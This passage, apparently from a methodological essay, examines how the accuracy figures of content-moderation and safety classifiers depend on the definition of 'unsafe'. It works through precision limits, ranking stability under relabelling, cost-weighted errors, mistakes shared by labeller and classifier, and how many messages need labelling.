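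A classifier can be inaccurate even when its trigger rate matches the true rate of harm. With typical examples in its prompt, Gemini 3.5 flagged 3.0% of the random Bluesky posts, close to the 2.4% that people considered unsafe. Its precision was 53% and its recall 67%, so out of 1,000 posts it flagged 30, of which 16 were unsafe, and missed 8 other unsafe posts. GPT-5.6 flagged 7.8%. Since only 2.4% of posts were unsafe, at least 5.4% of all posts had to be false alarms. The actual figure, about 5.7%, was close to that minimum only because GPT-5.6 caught nearly all the unsafe posts.

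The number of false alarms also depends on the definition. A cautious company might want its filter to catch every request for code that exploits a security flaw, because it can't tell an attacker from someone testing their own network. Flagging the tester's request inconveniences the tester either way, but it counts as a true positive under this definition and as a false alarm under one that covers only malicious requests.

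An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. A filter that triggers on 2% of all requests might trigger on 40% of those from security researchers and almost none from anyone else. The company could measure the filter's precision for each group by reading 200 random triggered requests from each and grading them under both definitions.

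## Whether accuracy figures can be compared across definitions

The platform's last report gave classifier A's precision as 27%, under the narrow definition. Its new report gives classifier B's precision as 63%, under the broad one. A sceptic might argue that this difference is worthless as a guide to the two classifiers:

1. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, so it depends on the definition of "positive".
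2. The two reports use different definitions.
3. Nobody has labelled the same messages under both definitions.
4. So the difference between 27% and 63% is no evidence about which classifier is better.

### Are the premises true?

Precision depends on both the definition of the positive class and how common positives are. Flores and colleagues warn that accuracy is generally not comparable between samples with different base rates, and the same is true of precision. Anyone who rejects the platform's comparison because the definitions differ should therefore also reject many comparisons that use a single definition.

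Definitions often differ even when reports seem to measure the same thing. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that test whether language models give harmful answers. All five take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. The researchers graded the same answers from 13 models with each benchmark's scorer, which consists of a judge model, its instructions and a cut-off. For answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer counted 97% as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer counted 12%. The judge models also differ, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

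Benchmarks for moderation models also differ in what they count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its users decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. In tests reported in *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), counting it as safe instead of unsafe raised the model's F1 from 64% to 81% on ToxicChat but lowered it from 86% to 82% on the prompts in Aegis2.0. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offers the explanation that some benchmarks count borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others count them as unsafe. An average F1 over several benchmarks, such as the one Zaratiana and colleagues report for GLiGuard on five sets of prompts, therefore combines several definitions of "unsafe".

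The premise that nobody has labelled the same cases twice holds for most published comparisons, including those of the malware classifiers and of Cohen and colleagues' sepsis models. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises hold, because the two reports can still limit the possible values of the missing figures.

### Limits without relabelling

Suppose both reports cover the same 10,000 messages and give the base rate, precision and recall. The flag rate is base rate × recall / precision, so a reader can work out that A flagged 296 messages and B flagged 522. The reader also knows that 100 messages are positive under the narrow definition and 400, including those 100, are positive under the broad one.

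Under the broad definition, A keeps its 80 correct flags and may gain up to 216 more. Under the narrow definition, B catches at least 30 threats, because it missed only 70 broad positives in total, and it can't catch more than 100. This gives the following limits:

| Figure missing from the reports | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's precision, broad definition | 27.0% | 100% | 67.6% |
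| A's recall, broad definition | 20% | 74% | 50% |
| B's precision, narrow definition | 5.7% | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| B's recall, narrow definition | 30% | 100% | 90% |

B finds more abuse than A, because its recall under the broad definition is 82.5% and A's can't exceed 74%. A flag from A is more likely to be a threat, because A's precision under the narrow definition is 27% and B's can't exceed 19.2%. Neither comparison requires relabelling any messages, so the reports alone provide some evidence about the classifiers.

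However, the limits don't show which classifier is more precise under the broad definition, because A's precision could be anywhere from 27% to 100% and B's is 63%. The argument also holds only if both reports cover the same messages, or at least the same mix. If B's messages came from a later month that contained 200 threats instead of 100, its precision under the narrow definition could be as high as 38%, and A's would no longer be certain to be higher. Most published figures come from different samples, so the sceptic is right about them on this point.

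### Do rankings survive?

Even if accuracy figures can't be compared across definitions, classifiers might still rank in the same order under each one. A platform could then use old results to choose a classifier, though the exact figures would be out of date.

A classifier with a large lead in accuracy stays ahead under the broader definition if few labels change. Broadening changes a classifier's accuracy by δ(2q − 1), where δ is the share of all messages whose label changes and q is the share of those that the classifier flags. One classifier's lead over another therefore changes by 2δ times the difference between their values of q. This change is at most 2δ, which is six percentage points on the platform. Smaller leads can be reversed. The rival classifier from the earlier comparison is 1.2 points more accurate than A under the narrow definition but 0.6 points less accurate under the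 broad one, because it flags only 10% of the hostile messages and A flags 40%.

Most of the evidence on rankings comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose labels researchers have corrected several times. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found 2,916 wrong labels among its 50,000 test images. Correcting or removing them left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images with a clear replacement label, the order almost reversed. NASNet fell from first under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If these images had made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 overall.

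Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) that new labels shrink the gaps between the best models. Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Recent tests found similar results. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole test set and judged about 12% of the old labels wrong. Of the ten models tested, the top two kept their places, while the third fell to fifth and the fifth to seventh. On 2,763 images where a single new label contradicted the old one, the best model overall had the lowest accuracy of the ten. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared 103 models on photographs from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model could not classify. Nearly a third of these photographs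 had no correct label, but correcting them changed the order of only 3 or 4% of pairs of models, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Correcting mislabeled examples can also change rankings substantially. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found mistakes in 53% of the examples in part of BIRD, a benchmark that asks AI agents to turn questions into database queries. They corrected a random sample of 100 examples and graded 16 agents again. Some agents moved nine places, one rose from seventh to first, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.32. With only 100 examples, a few corrections can reorder agents with similar scores, but the agent that rose to first gained 19 percentage points.

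All these studies corrected mistakes. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* points out that researchers who relabel a benchmark usually present the new labels as better, not as the result of a different but equally defensible definition. Rankings hardly changed when *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) simulated random errors, but simulations of this kind also don't show what happens when every case of a certain kind changes its label.

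Ding and colleagues' data come closer to a real broadening. Their annotators rated the severity of 4,000 texts on a five-level scale, the lowest level being harmless. The narrowest definition of unsafe includes the top two levels, the middle definition includes the top three, and the broadest includes the top four. The table shows each classifier's F1 on the 2,000 texts that are user prompts, and its rank among seven existing classifiers.

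| Classifier | Narrowest | Middle | Broadest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.8 | 73.8% (1st) | 79.9% (1st) | 78.1% (4th) |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% (2nd) | 77.6% (2nd) | 71.0% (5th) |
| BingoGuard | 68.3% (3rd) | 72.5% (5th) | 81.8% (2nd) |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.1% (4th) | 75.2% (3rd) | 83.0% (1st) |
| Flagging everything | 40.0% | 54.5% | 66.7% |

The last row gives the F1 from flagging everything, which rises because the share of unsafe texts rises from 25% to 50%. F1 scores therefore aren't comparable across columns. Qwen3Guard's F1 is 16 points higher under the broadest definition than under the narrowest, yet its lead over flagging everything is 11 points smaller. Classifiers can be compared fairly within a column, since all were tested on the same texts and labels, but their ranking changes a great deal between columns. The two general-purpose language models lead under the narrowest definition,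 and the two specialised safety models lead under the broadest. The order changed even though Ding and colleagues adjusted each classifier's threshold or instructions to each definition.

Their own model, FlexGuard, beat all seven under every definition once they had set its threshold using labelled examples. A clear winner may therefore stay first even when classifiers with similar scores change order. Research on grading language models for safety has found a similar pattern. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the prompts and scorers, the safest and least safe models moved little in the ranking, but one in the middle, fine-tuned for finance, moved by as many as nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models with 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Two versions typically disagreed about the order of only one of the 15 pairs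 of models, usually a pair in the middle of the ranking.

### Counting costs instead of errors

The platform could also compare classifiers by the harm their mistakes do. If a miss does nine units of harm and a false alarm does one, A's 20 misses and 216 false alarms under the narrow definition do 20 × 9 + 216 = 396 units. A unit of harm seems to mean the same thing whatever counts as positive.

Under the broad definition, however, A's total penalty is 200 × 9 + 96 = 1,896 units. The messages and A's flags are the same, but each hostile message that A ignores now adds nine units. A measure that rewards correct decisions can improve under the same change of definition. The version of net benefit that Flores and colleagues use would give A one point for each positive it flags and, with these penalties, a ninth of a point for each negative it leaves alone. A's average per message rises from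 0.116 to 0.126, because the hostile messages it flags now earn a full point each.

A platform can keep the same error penalties when the definition changes if it attaches them to kinds of message instead of labels. Suppose it assigns nine points for ignoring a threat, one for ignoring a hostile message, one for flagging a harmless message and none for flagging a hostile message. A's mistakes then total 456 points and B's total 342, whatever the current definition counts as positive. If the platform instead cares only about threats and regards flags on hostile messages as wasted effort, A's mistakes total 396 points and B's total 522.

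Of the three replies, this one offers the best measure, because the platform has to state what it wants. But it still requires relabelling. To calculate these totals, the platform must know how many threats and how many hostile messages each classifier missed, so someone has to tell the two apart.

### Mistakes that the labeller and the classifier share

Reference labels contain mistakes under any definition. If a classifier makes the same mistakes as the labeller, it will seem more accurate than it is.

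Classifier B misses 60 hostile messages. Suppose they are all sarcastic, and a labeller who applies the broad definition also mistakes sarcasm for friendliness. The labels then contain 340 positives instead of 400, and B catches 330 of them. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the labeller missed 60 hostile messages that B flags.

| Reference labels | B's recall | B's precision |
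|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82.5% | 63.2% |
| Labeller misses the same 60 messages as B | 97.1% | 63.2% |
| Labeller misses 60 messages that B flags | 79.4% | 51.7% |

If the labeller missed sarcasm, an improved classifier would appear less precise than it was. A classifier that flagged everything B flags plus the 60 sarcastic messages would have a true precision of 67.0%, but its measured precision would be 56.7% because those 60 flags would count as false alarms. The platform would conclude that B was better.

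For a binary classifier, in general,

agreement = 1 − classifier's error rate − labeller's error rate + 2 × share of cases both get wrong.

Agreement with the labels therefore overstates accuracy when the classifier repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes.

Classifiers learn their labellers' habits. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has classes for all of them. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing among the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label on 30% of these photographs. Two strong models matched it on 71%, so they had evidently learned which object the labellers tended to name. In Guo's test, 13% of the best model's apparent successes were for classes that later annotators did not find in the image. Reward models, which score other models' answers, can show a similar pattern. *Auditing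 LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

The risk grows when language models produce the labels for grading other language models. Volkov and colleagues warn that such a benchmark may measure agreement with the model that labelled it. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compare their safety classifier with six other models on ten public benchmark sets. In one version of the test, they removed the 16% of items whose original label conflicted with the company's policy according to two language models, both of which were among the six.

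The filter can favour the models that helped to remove items. Suppose one of them disagrees with 20% of the original labels, including the 16% that it helped to remove. It then disagrees with only 4 of every 84 remaining labels, so its accuracy appears to rise from 80% to 95%. A model with as many mistakes, spread evenly over all the items, would stay at 80%. Part of the gain may be legitimate, because a label can be right under the benchmark's policy and wrong under the company's. *CourtGuard* (2026) says this of the labels it changed for a similar reason. Ovalle and colleagues also report scores on the original labels, so readers can see the filter's effect.

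A person who labels a sample without seeing any model's answer can catch mistakes that the models share. Guo asked two language models to find wrong labels in ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult photographs, and asked one person to label 200 of the images independently. The person could decide on a label for 140 of them and found about 14 wrong labels, whereas the two models had jointly identified one.

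### What to report

Every report should name the version of the definition it used, because the definition can change while the category's name stays the same. The version should include the rule for undecided cases. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity* also recommends reporting how many cases were undecided, since the base rate can depend heavily on how they are counted.

When the definition changes, the platform should label one sample under both versions and run both classifiers on it. This needn't double the work. If readers sort each message once into threat, hostile or neither, the labels under both definitions follow, just as Ding and colleagues got three sets of labels from one severity rating. The results fit in a small table:

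| | Messages | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core cases (threats) | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Added cases (hostile) | 300 | 120 | 240 |
| Neither | 9,600 | 96 | 192 |
| All | 10,000 | 296 | 522 |

From these counts, a reader can calculate precision, recall, accuracy and F1 for either classifier under either definition, and apply their own costs.

Core and added cases need separate rows because a combined recall can hide a serious loss. B's recall under the broad definition would still be 82.5% if it caught all 300 hostile messages but only 30 of the 100 threats.

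The flag rate belongs in the report because it puts limits on precision and recall, even for untested definitions. It also determines the reviewers' workload, which F1 doesn't measure. In Ovalle and colleagues' main test, Iris Content Guard and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of the safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%.

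### How many messages to label

The new information in a doubly labelled sample is mainly q, the share of added cases that the classifier flags. To estimate q within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the number of added cases must be at least

1.96² × q(1 − q) / 0.05².

The required sample size is largest when q is 50%, at 385. If q is 10%, a sample of 139 is enough, but nobody knows q in advance, so 385 is the safe choice.

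The 385 messages must all be added cases, which make up only 3% of the platform's messages. Readers would need to check about 12,800 random messages to find them, which would take 107 hours at 30 seconds each. More careful labelling takes longer. Ding and colleagues' annotators labelled about 25 texts an hour from scratch, and at that pace the job would take over 500 hours. They reached 90 an hour by correcting a language model's suggestions, which would cut the job to about 140 hours but could bring back shared mistakes.

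Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately saves about half the work. Hostile messages make up 41% of the messages A flags and 2% of those it doesn't. Readers could label about 900 flagged and 5,500 unflagged messages from a longer period, then weight the results by the true size of each group. Skipping the unflagged messages would leave out every added case that A misses, so q would appear to be 100%.

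If added cases were only 0.1% of messages, a random sample would need 385,000 messages, which would take about 3,200 hours to label. The platform may not need such a precise estimate. With core cases at 1% of messages, added cases would be only one in eleven positives, so an error of 20 points in q would change the combined recall by less than two points. Estimating q to within 20 points would take about 25 added cases, or 25,000 messages and some 210 hours of labelling. This smaller sample would not be enough if the definition was broadened specifically to catch the rare added cases, as it might be for credible bomb threats, because the platform would then need a precise estimate of q itself.
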